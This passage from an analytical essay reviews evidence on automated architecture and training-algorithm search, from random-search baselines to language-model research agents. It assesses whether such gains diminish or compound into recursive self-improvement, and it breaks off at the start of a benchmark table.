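Pham and colleagues had compared ENAS with only one random design from that space. Without cutout, the ENAS design had an error of 3.54 per cent, against 6.77 per cent for the random one. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computation as DARTS. Their program trained many random designs briefly, dropped the weakest and trained the rest for longer. The best had an error of 2.85 per cent, slightly below the published figure for ENAS, although DARTS did better. Random search with shared weights came close to DARTS on images and gave the best result of any architecture search on Penn Treebank. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods from leading conferences and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

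Singh, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of the Learning Progress in Neural Architecture Search Techniques*, tested whether the ENAS controller produces better designs as it trains. They fully trained designs from the start and end of the controller's training. In three runs on CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 96.1 per cent for the early designs and 95.6 per cent for the late ones, and they concluded that the controller had made no measurable progress. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two of the five early designs were about 3 points worse than the rest, and none of the late ones were. The search may therefore have helped to avoid an occasional bad design, though five runs are too few to tell. Singh and colleagues also found a likely cause for the lack of progress, which is that the controller was learning from a nearly useless reward. The reward was a design's accuracy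 with the shared weights, and in a sample of designs from halfway through a search, it had no positive correlation with accuracy after full training.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each pairing of method and dataset, they trained eight designs found by search and eight random ones from the same search space, using the same training recipe. In 13 of the 40 pairings, the designs found by search did worse on average. The largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points, while switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate added more than 3 points. With the elaborate recipe, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15 per cent accuracy, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

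### Why the gains were small

People had already done most of the designing when they defined the search space. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS used, and all of them reached accuracies between 96.18 and 97.56 per cent, with a mean of 97.03 and a standard deviation of 0.23. Replacing the available operations with a cruder set lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. The overall plan, in which identical blocks feed into one another in a fixed pattern, mattered more than anything the search could change. Evolution and reinforcement learning also seemed to approach the same maximum accuracy when Real and colleagues ran both in one search space.

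We can estimate how quickly returns diminish in such a space. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.23, the best of 10 random designs should score about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.51. But part of each lead is luck. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, so they agreed on the order of about 74 per cent of pairs. For a bell curve, this implies an ordinary correlation of about 0.68, so the best design's lead should shrink to about 68 per cent of its original size when the design is retrained.

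| Random designs tried | Lead of the best score (points) | Lead after retraining (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Each tenfold increase in trials adds less than the one before. Returns in the real space may diminish even faster, since the best of the 214 designs led by 0.53 points, less than the 0.63 that the bell curve predicts. A better search strategy can reach a given lead with fewer trials, but it can't find designs that the space doesn't contain.

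Testing small networks to save compute adds another problem, because the best small network may not be the best large one. DARTS searches with 8 blocks and then builds a final network with 20. When Yang and colleagues changed the number of blocks in 32 designs, some moved up or down the ranking by as many as 18 places. Results can also change with the dataset. The DARTS language model came close to the best human designs on Penn Treebank, but on WikiText-2, a larger collection of text, it had a worse perplexity (69.6) than a well-tuned LSTM (65.9).

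These results support premise 4 within a fixed search space, but they are much harder to extend to all possible designs. Returns were falling in the spaces the programs searched while a much better architecture for language, the transformer, lay outside all of them. A team of people published it in 2017. A new search space can restart the curve of diminishing returns from a higher point, so the premise also depends on how hard it is to find better spaces.

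### Searches that began with the transformer

In 2019, So, Liang and Le at Google started an evolutionary search from the transformer. To save computation, their program trained every candidate briefly and gave longer training only to those that passed a series of tests. The resulting model, the Evolved Transformer, scored 29.8 BLEU on English-to-German translation, where BLEU measures overlap with human translations.

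The size of this gain depends on the comparison. *AutoTrans* (2020) lists a smaller Evolved Transformer at 28.4 BLEU, against 27.1 for an ordinary transformer. But *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports 29.2 for a well-trained ordinary transformer of the larger size and 29.7 for a network found by random search over different widths, so better training had closed most of the gap. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the Evolved Transformer search at up to $150,000 on 200 specialised chips. Its own gradient-based search cost about $1,250 on eight GPUs, and the resulting designs did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

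So and colleagues then widened the search space, letting evolution rearrange the basic mathematical operations in a transformer's code. *Primer* (2021) attributes most of the resulting gain to two changes. One squares the output of a common function, so that max(0, x) becomes max(0, x)². The other mixes each token's numbers in attention (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another) with the corresponding numbers for the tokens just before it. The team reported that a 500-million-weight Primer model reached the same loss as a comparable transformer with about a quarter of the computation. Either change takes only a few lines of code. Nvidia used the squared function in its Nemotron-4 models, but most open language models still use SwiGLU, even though it did worse in Primer's experiments.

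Published improvements often fail when other people try them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase with one training recipe. Most of them, including the Evolved Transformer, didn't lower the loss in a model with about 220 million weights. Narang and colleagues suggest that many changes may depend on details of the original code or help only in the setting where their inventors tried them.

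*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer changes in models with 1.2 billion weights, and checked ten methods at 3 billion. Even if all 20 changes were useless and each had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64 per cent of the time. After a correction for this, only two passed at 1.2 billion weights. One of the two then failed at 3 billion, where training broke down within 3,500 steps in all three runs.

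Both studies are good evidence that useful changes to a mature architecture are rare, though their shared recipes may be unfair to changes that need different hyperparameters. The 2026 study also started from a better design, modelled on Meta's Llama. That design already included SwiGLU and a simpler way of rescaling each layer's inputs, both of which had done well in the 2021 tests. Some of the earlier gains had therefore become part of the standard that later ideas had to beat, which is one reason returns diminish.

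### Searching for training algorithms

AutoML-Zero, published in 2020 by Real and colleagues at Google, had one of the widest search spaces anyone has tried. It evolved entire learning algorithms from empty programs, using only basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. On small tasks, such as telling two kinds of photograph apart, it rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, and later added useful techniques, including a form of weight averaging. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, its best algorithm reached 84.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network.

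This shows that an automated search can find much more than small variations on a human design. But the methods it rediscovered were mostly decades old, and good programs were so rare that random search failed on all but the easiest tasks. Widening the search space removes limits set by human designers but makes each discovery far harder.

The search that led to Lion, an update rule that Google researchers published in 2023, used a narrower space and started from AdamW, the standard rule for training language models. Each trial took at most about 20 minutes on one chip, and a full search ran on 100 chips for about three days. Many programs that won these small trials did badly on larger ones, so the team tested the winners on progressively larger tasks. They then simplified the best program by hand:

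w ← w − η[sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) + λw]

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

Here g is the gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, and β₁ and β₂ set how quickly older gradients fade from the average. The term λw pulls the weights gently towards zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount, since Lion uses only the sign of the average. AdamW also tracks the typical size of each weight's gradient, so it stores two extra numbers per weight where Lion stores one. For the billion-weight model, at four bytes per number, Lion would save 4 gigabytes of memory.

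Lion's developers reported gains of up to 2 percentage points on ImageNet and up to a fivefold reduction in computation on a larger image collection. They reported more modest gains for language models, which independent tests have mostly failed to reproduce. In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues found that Lion had no advantage over an ordinary optimiser whose learning rate fell to zero within the same amount of computation. Zhao and colleagues compared several optimisers on language models in 2024 and found that Lion, Adam and one other did about equally well after tuning.

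In 2025, Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned AdamW and ten other training algorithms separately at several model sizes. Lion again performed about as well as AdamW. AdamW needed 1.4 times as much computation as the fastest algorithms, including the human-designed Muon, on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as much on models with 1.2 billion. A trial on only the smallest models would have made the gains look much more valuable than they were. The tests don't contradict Lion's results on images, and Lion does save memory. But they suggest that much of the apparent progress in training algorithms comes from poorly tuned baselines.

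### Starting from a trained network

The searches described so far train each final design from scratch. For a large language model, this is the kind of expensive round that Cannell based his estimate on. A round could be much cheaper if a new architecture could start with the weights of an old one.

Net2Net, which Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens published in 2015, enlarges a trained network without changing its outputs. If a unit has output h and an outgoing weight of 6, the next layer receives 6h. Net2Net adds a copy of the unit and gives each of the two an outgoing weight of 3, so the next layer still receives 3h + 3h = 6h. To make a network deeper, it inserts a layer that at first returns its input unchanged. The larger network therefore starts with the old network's loss, and further training can use the new weights to reduce it.

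This lets the engineers get past the size limit of their converged model. Under the constants fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling its billion weights would cut the part of the loss due to its finite size by about 0.08 nats, without a new kind of layer. The larger model would take twice as much compute to run and need more training.

It is less clear how much training this saves. In 2024, Du and colleagues stacked copies of a small model's trained layers to start a model with 7 billion weights. The larger model needed 194 billion tokens to reach a loss that normally took 300 billion. But Kaddour and colleagues had tested layer stacking on smaller models, and its gains vanished when the baseline's learning rate fell to zero.

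A trained network can also serve as a teacher during the search. In 2020, Liu and colleagues at Google rewarded a controller for a student's accuracy after distillation instead of after ordinary training. Different teachers led to different student architectures, which learned better from their teachers than architectures found by ordinary search did. An architecture that suits ordinary training may therefore be wrong for a distilled student, so changing the architecture can improve even a well-distilled network.

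Nvidia's Puzzle (2024) applies a similar idea to large language models, replacing parts of a trained model with ones that need less computation. For each of the 80 layers in Llama-3.1-70B, it considers six versions of the attention part and nine of the part that follows it. Some versions are smaller, some are simple linear replacements, and some remove the part. This gives 54 combinations per layer, or about 10¹³⁸ possible models, which is far too many to test, so Puzzle trains each replacement separately to reproduce the output of the part it replaces. This takes at most (6 + 9) × 80 = 1,200 small training jobs. Puzzle then measures how much each replacement harms the model and adds up the harm to predict the performance of a whole combination. A standard optimisation program picks the combination with the least predicted harm that meets a limit on speed and memory.

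Adding up the damage ignores how replacements affect one another, so a final round of distillation trains the assembled model as a whole. The resulting model had 51 billion weights, kept 98.4 per cent of the original's average benchmark score and produced text 2.17 times as fast. It needed 45 billion tokens of training, about 0.3 per cent of what Meta had used for the original. Changing an architecture therefore doesn't always require another full training run, although this change made the model slightly less capable.

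Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron (2025) went further in changing the architecture. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model close in size to the one in the example, and kept the weights outside the attention layers fixed during the search. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so it gets slower as the text gets longer. The developers searched for the layers where ordinary attention mattered most, and replaced most of the others with a new type of layer that needs the same amount of computation for each token, however long the text is. The resulting 2-billion-weight model performed about as well as several models of similar size, or better. It generated text up to 53.6 times as fast as one of them, though only with very long inputs.

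Jet-Nemotron's higher benchmark scores are weaker evidence that the new architecture is more capable. The developers trained the final model on about 400 billion more tokens, including much mathematics and computer code, so better data may explain part of the gain. The speed is easier to attribute to the search because it comes directly from layers that need less computation. Most later work of this kind has also aimed at speed. In early 2026, Nvidia adapted Puzzle to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and produced a faster version with 88 billion weights and similar accuracy.

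Greater speed can still make a system more capable if a checker can recognise correct answers. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, a version 2.17 times as fast can make 217 attempts in the time the original takes to make 100, which raises the chance of at least one success from 63 to 89 per cent. Reinforcement learning also takes less time when generation is faster. But a search that rewards new parts for copying the old ones can't add knowledge that the original model lacked. The search is also limited to a list of replacements, which people wrote for both Puzzle and Jet-Nemotron. A language model that writes code can propose parts that aren't on such a list.

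## Search run by language-model agents

A language model proposes changes to a training program by writing code, so the search space includes any program the computer can run. An agent could replace the attention layers, write a new loss function, reorder the training text or delete half the program.

A space this large would be useless without a guide, as the random searches with AutoML-Zero showed. A language model has learned from papers and code about machine learning, so its edits usually run and are often sensible. If each trial has probability p of finding an improvement, the search needs 1/p trials on average. With five-minute trials on one chip, that takes more than nine years if p is one in a million, but under three hours if p is one in 35.

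Yang argues in his Stanford thesis that AI can explore more configurations of a training algorithm in this way than researchers could try by hand. But a model that has learned from existing methods may mostly propose variations on them, which would narrow the search. Premise 4 depends mainly on how large the gains are and how quickly they shrink.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, combines a language model with evolutionary search. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

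1. A programmer supplies a working program, some instructions and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model responds with a modified program.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles and runs this program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. If the program is correct and scores well, it goes into the database, and later prompts can build on it.

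This is close to the evolution that Real and colleagues used, except that a language model makes the changes instead of them being random. Keeping only the best program could trap the search in a dead end, so AlphaEvolve also keeps a variety of others. For example, it can evolve several populations separately, or keep the best program of each length.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A routine that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so this one must have accounted for about 5 per cent of the total. Eliminating it would have saved only that 5 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so a model slightly shortened its successors' training. The change was to the systems code and didn't affect what the network could learn.

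People have to get the evaluator right because it determines what the search finds. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One large run tested about 2,500 designs. Before a run like this, the researchers typically built a test environment, tried a small search, and worked out why results on held-out data were worse than the scores AlphaEvolve had optimised. They also had to train each design with several random seeds to reduce the effect of luck.

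### What a count of discoveries measures

The boldest claim about this kind of search is about ASI-ARCH, a system that looks for new forms of linear attention, which summarises earlier text in a fixed-size memory. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), first released as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, reports that ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments without human intervention and found 105 new designs, "with no saturation in sight". The original version also claimed that the number of discoveries rose linearly with computation, and called this a scaling law for scientific discovery.

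The number of discoveries can grow linearly while the gains shrink. Suppose an agent learns nothing from its experiments, the quality of its designs follows a bell curve, and 5.9 per cent of them beat a fixed baseline, as 105 of 1,773 did.

| Designs tried | Designs that beat the baseline | Lead of the best design (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 592 | 2.3 |

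Each tenfold increase in trials yields ten times as many "discoveries" but improves the best design by less than the previous increase did. A stricter count would include only designs that beat all earlier ones. If designs of random quality arrive in random order, the expected number of such records after n trials is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n, which is only about 8 for n = 1,773.

The 105 designs also passed a fairly weak test. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which gives the same totals, reports that they outperformed DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design, in models with about 340 million weights trained on 1 billion tokens. That is about 3 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 for a compute-optimal run, so a design could pass by learning quickly early in training. The search began with about 150 notes from 100 papers, so it drew heavily on human research.

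ASI-ARCH's developers extracted design rules from its successful models and report that these rules also helped three other families of linear-attention models, which suggests that the search found more than lucky variations. A stronger test would be to train the best designs for much longer, alongside well-tuned versions of the newest human designs, as other researchers did with the proposed changes to the transformer.

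### Autoresearch and classical methods

In March 2026, Karpathy said that his autoresearch agent had made about 700 changes to his small language-model project over two days, and that about 20 of them lowered the loss. He then applied the successful changes together to a model with twice as many layers, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11 per cent. The gains carried over to the larger model, though it was still tiny by current standards.

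Karpathy's result doesn't show whether a much simpler program could have done as well. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine search methods on the autoresearch task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one chip, divided into trials of up to five minutes, and ran it three times with different random seeds. They measured loss in bits per byte of text, where one byte is about one letter of English.

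The classical methods could change only 14 settings, such as the number of layers and several learning rates, while the code-editing agents could change anything in the training program. One classical method, TPE, divides past trials into a good group and the rest, then proposes settings that are common in the first group and rare in the second. Another, CMA-ES, samples settings from a normal distribution, which it shifts and stretches towards the settings that worked.

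The team also built a hybrid, Centaur. CMA-ES makes a proposal for every trial, but in 30 per cent of trials a language model receives the proposal and CMA-ES's internal state, and can replace the proposal with its own. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 pieces of text at a time. The language model changed this to 64, which suits the chip better, and switched to a form of attention that uses less memory. That trial scored better than any earlier one in the run.

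| Method | Best loss (bits per byte, mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Starting program | about 0.991 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

TPE and Claude Opus 4.6 are effectively tied. Their difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of its standard error, so their ranking could easily change in a repeat experiment. Centaur's lead of 0.0029 over TPE is a little more than twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive after three runs each. A hybrid with a small language model of 0.8 billion weights did almost as well, reaching 0.9744 when the model intervened in only 10 per cent of trials, though this result comes from two runs at the best of several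 ratios the team tried.

Even the best method lowered the loss by only 1.7 per cent, and Ferreira and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement after about 300 trials. This is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it may seem, because each method ran for only a day, enough for 288 full five-minute trials. Some methods ran many more than 300 trials, but only because many of their proposals ran out of memory and failed within seconds. The best methods stopped at between about 300 and 345 trials, so we can't tell from the experiment how much they would have gained from another day.

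The language models also had no tools, so they could not look up papers or analyse the code before proposing a change. Stronger models did better at editing code. A model with 0.8 billion weights made no progress, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched the best classical method. But even though the models could write any program, they did not get a better result than the best classical method got by adjusting 14 numbers.

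### Searching whole training recipes

Agents do better when they can learn from one another's experiments, as Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. They gave groups of agents three existing training programs to improve. Each agent specialised in one area, such as the architecture or the learning-rate schedule, and all could read a shared record of earlier edits, scores and failures. In 1,197 trials without human intervention, the agents found 45 improvements that satisfied all the rules.

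The longest search ran 900 trials on Parameter Golf, a contest in which a language model must fit into 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight chips. The agents started from a leading public entry and improved on the best result so far 36 times. Independent random designs would have done so only about 7 times, so the agents were building on what they had found. When Ning and colleagues took away the shared record, the agents found only 3 improvements in 200 trials, compared with 16 when they had it, and none in the last 125.

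The returns still fell quickly. The first 200 trials lowered the loss from 1.0810 to 1.0731 bits per byte, and the next 700 lowered it only to 1.0722. The whole search reduced the loss by 0.81 per cent, but it started from a program that many people had already worked to improve.

The agents had more room to improve another small language model because its starting program was less polished. They raised its average score across many benchmarks from 0.162 to 0.224, a gain of 38.7 per cent. They found a faster way to run the attention layers, then used the time saved to train on more text. The target rose from 12 training tokens per weight in the original program to 130 in the final one. More than half of the gain came from a single trial that increased the amount of text. On the third program, an image classifier, the agents reduced training time by 4.6 per cent, partly by skipping checks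 that were needed only for the log.

Ning and colleagues conclude that their agents combined and adapted known techniques but proposed nothing as new as the transformer was, even though about 13 per cent of the trials came from architecture specialists or involved architecture changes.

Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents can do real architecture search. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on a program that recognises collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94 per cent of the variation in scores. However, the agents were combining existing parts, choosing from six networks for processing the video, five for relating its frames over time and four ways of pooling the results. The choice of video network mattered most, and all of the best 100 designs used the same one, which other researchers had already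 trained.

Knowing which part to choose was valuable at the start. After 50 trials, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random designs. After that, the improvement was very slow. Li fitted the best score after N trials with the formula

best score = a − bN^(−c)

and found c = 0.11 for the period after the last major bug had been fixed. With this exponent, halving the remaining distance to the limit a takes about 550 times as many trials. Much of the earlier improvement had come from fixing bugs. Li attributes the slow progress to the agents' exploring many kinds of design. This is a single project by one author, and the scores in its search comparison are well above the 0.9245 it gives for its best design, so the exponent needs independent confirmation.

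### Changing how a model learns

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure in *AI4AI-Bench* whether agents can improve training algorithms themselves. They chose ten research programs, each with a different kind of algorithm. The tasks include fine-tuning a model to write code, distillation, reinforcement learning, teaching a model to forget particular facts, generating molecules, averaging the weights of several networks and pruning a network.

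An agent gets four hours on one powerful chip to read a program, change it and test ideas with a quick measurement. The benchmark then keeps only the code, runs it from the start for up to 12 hours and scores the result on a final test that the agent could not use. The original algorithm goes through the same procedure, so a gain over it has to come from the agent's changes.

To compare ten different measurements, Chi and colleagues convert each result x into a score. For a result better than the original program's, the formula is

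score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (φ(x) − φ_b)/(φ* − φ_b)

where φ converts the result to a scale on which higher is better, φ_b is the original program's value and φ* is the theoretical optimum. The original algorithm therefore scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Worse results fall between 0 and 0.1, and a submission that produces no usable model scores 0.

The team tested six AI systems, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, which is a sixth of the way from the original algorithms to the optimum. In 124 attempts, the agent made the program worse. About two thirds of those attempts scored between 0.09 and 0.1, a small loss, but 19 produced no usable model.

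These averages look low partly because some of the optima are impossible to reach. In the pruning task, the agent has to remove 70 per cent of the weights from a language model called OPT-6.7B. The original method leaves a perplexity of 53.4, and the best submissions reduced this to 13.0. The benchmark sets the optimum at a perplexity of 1, which would require a model to predict every token with certainty. On this scale the best submissions score

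0.1 + 0.9 × (ln 53.4 − ln 13.0)/(ln 53.4 − ln 1) = 0.42

But in published tests, the unpruned model had a perplexity of about 10.9. If we use that as the optimum, the same submissions score 0.90. Further training could take a pruned model below 10.9, so this isn't a strict limit either, but it's a far more realistic target than 1. Similarly, a perfect score on the distillation task would require a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve every problem in a demanding mathematics competition.

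A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the agents missed large gains. Comparing results with the original algorithms is safer, and it shows that the successes were concentrated in a few tasks. Pruning and one reinforcement-learning task account for about 70 per cent of the total net gain. In the distillation task, which is closest to the problem facing the engineers with the billion-weight model, the original method solved 43.6 per cent of the competition problems. Only 5 of the 29 submissions beat it, and the best solved 44.9 per cent.

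A separate language model classified what each submission had changed. Of the 263 submissions it could classify, 141 changed only run settings, such as the length, the learning rate or which saved copy to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its loss, training signal, update rule or data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141.

That difference doesn't prove that changing the learning method caused the higher scores because, as Chi and colleagues point out, stronger systems were more likely to attempt such changes. Without the reinforcement-learning task, the scores are closer, at 0.182 against 0.128. When agents were given more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8 per cent at the lowest setting to 64 per cent at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

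The most successful submissions replaced the original method with an existing one that suited the task better. The reinforcement-learning task was Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, and the original program solved 17 per cent of the test puzzles. Several agents wrote or used a solver to label each position with its best move, then trained the model to imitate those moves. Five of these models solved every puzzle.

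In the pruning task, the original method did no training after removing the weights. One agent added a round of distillation and further training, so part of its gain came from computation that the original method didn't use. In the weight-averaging task, another agent first rewrote the test to run in 0.38 seconds instead of 190, so it could try about 500 times as many combinations in the same time.

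These examples weaken premise 4 in one respect, because a gain can be large and fairly easy to find if nobody has applied the right known method to a problem. They provide much less evidence about how hard it is to invent a better method once people have tried all the known ones.

### Faster training code

Agents have made much larger gains when the task is to make the same training run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

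This is good evidence that models have become much better at this kind of work. As Anthropic warns, it doesn't mean the company can train its own models 52 times faster. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Without doing less arithmetic, code that uses 1 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most 100 times as fast, and code that uses half can become at most twice as fast. Developers put a lot of effort into the code for their largest training runs, so it probably has much less room to improve. People competing for speed records in training small models have also made large cumulative gains, so a few hours of human work is a low standard for comparison.

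Anthropic argues that research advances mostly by small steps, and that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. If so, agents that only combine known techniques could still speed up most of the work. This reasonably answers the complaint that such agents invent nothing fundamental, but it does not settle premise 5.

### From small trials to large models

Most of these searches depend on trials that take minutes. But a single trial can use hundreds of chip-hours for a language model with at least 7 billion weights, or one trained on at least 20 billion tokens, according to *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026). A developer can run only a few trials at that size.

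Guo and colleagues therefore trained an agent to predict how good settings change as models grow. They collected the results of experiments that had taken more than a million chip-hours, so that the agent could look up the outcome of a proposed trial within seconds. During training, they gave the agent the best settings from small experiments, and it had to choose settings for medium-sized ones. They tested it on larger experiments, with models of up to 7 billion weights, and report that it did better than the other methods they tried. This could greatly reduce the computation needed for large searches, but the agent chose only among familiar options, such as the number of layers, the learning rate and the mixture of training data. It would have no earlier experiments to learn from if the search included a new kind of layer.

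*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) returns to searching for new designs, with a stronger model and fewer trials than ASI-ARCH. Its 16 agents run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and share a budget of 80 research rounds. After each agent has had one turn, a rule picks the next agent from those that have done well and those that have had few turns. The agents test designs with about 150 million weights, and the researchers then enlarge the best to 1.3 billion.

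This set-up corrects some of the weaknesses of counting discoveries. A design that needs more computation per token gets fewer training tokens, so it can't win just by using more computation. The baseline is GDN2, a linear-attention design from 2026, which is harder to beat than DeltaNet. But a design that succeeds at 1.3 billion weights could still fail in a much larger model, as the recent test of 20 changes to the transformer showed.

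## Whether one improvement makes the next one easier

According to premise 5, one gain does not make the next one sufficiently easier. Most of the searches described so far can't test this, because the searcher stayed the same throughout. Karpathy's agent found about 20 changes that lowered the loss of a small language model, but those changes did not make the model behind the agent any better at research. Testing premise 5 requires improving the searcher itself, then measuring whether it has become better at finding improvements.

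### Three kinds of loop

A machinist who wants an accurate screw could cut a hundred and keep the best. This is repeated search by a fixed searcher, as in random architecture search. The machinist could also measure the best screw so far and correct its errors in the next one. This is *successive improvement*, because each round starts from the result of the last, and most agents that edit training code work this way. But a lathe also contains a screw, which guides the cutting tool, so installing the best new screw in the lathe would make the next one more accurate. This is *recursive self-improvement*, in which the improved system also helps make the next improvement.

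Writers disagree about how much feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. Researchers at METR describe three definitions. The one used by Karpathy, Elon Musk and LessWrong includes any feedback, Lambert's requires growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark's requires growth to be fully autonomous. The METR researchers avoid the term in their own technical work and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". A company whose engineers use a chatbot to write training code already meets the loosest definition, so a claim that recursive self-improvement has begun may mean very little.

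Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification is closer to premise 5. It distinguishes *weak* recursive self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns, from the *strong* kind, which raises the ability to improve. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) count architecture search as weak and judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

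### How gains compound

Suppose each round makes a system 10 per cent better. After ten rounds it is about 2.6 times as good (1.1¹⁰). If each gain is only 60 per cent of the one before, the rounds add 10 per cent, 6 per cent, 3.6 per cent and so on, and the total improvement levels off near 27 per cent. If each gain is 1.2 times the one before, growth is faster than exponential.

| Rounds | Each gain 0.6 times the last | Every gain 10% | Each gain 1.2 times the last |
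|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 2.59 | 9.53 |

After three rounds, the last two columns differ by only 6 per cent, which noise in the benchmark could easily hide. The table also leaves out compute. If each round takes twice as much compute as the one before, doubling the total allows only about one more round, even if gains hold steady at 10 per cent.

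You can't tell from the size of the gains which kind of loop produced them. A fixed searcher can make steady gains for a while if the starting system is poor, and a recursive loop can run out of things to improve. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes ECG-RSI, a system that revises the procedure that produces its own training data. Over three rounds, its successive gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points. Letting the procedure keep changing worked better than freezing it after the first round, but the gains still shrank much faster than those in the first column of the table.

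### AIDE²

In September 2026, the company Weco AI published AIDE², a system that rewrites the harness of an AI research agent (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). AIDE² has two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, the research agent receives a program and a score to improve. It edits the program repeatedly until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the language model and running the code, and then submits one version. The tasks include training models, solving competition problems that reward clever approximations, and improving the harnesses of other agents. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents, then rewrites the best one so far. The new research agent attempts all the tasks several times and replaces the previous best only if its average grade is higher.

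The fixed budget prevents a research agent from winning by using more resources. As a further safeguard, the agent sees only a public score while it works and is graded on private data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on the public score but failed on the private one.

In eight days without human intervention, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older one, and about 60 per cent of the gain only brought it level with the production agent. Two further complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

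The number of accepted proposals is weak evidence of progress, because luck alone can produce new records. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop whose 99 proposals were all exactly as good as the starting system would still accept about 4.2 of them on average. The three AIDE² runs averaged 4.3. This doesn't show that the gains were luck, since real rewrites vary in quality and many are worse than the agent they would replace. But evidence of progress has to come from tests that weren't used to decide which rewrites to accept.

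AIDE² does much better on that evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four outside benchmarks covering programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench), research code (FML-Bench) and a physics-based weather model (WeatherBench 2). Each benchmark has its own scale, and the ranges are one standard error.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
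|---|---|---|---|---|
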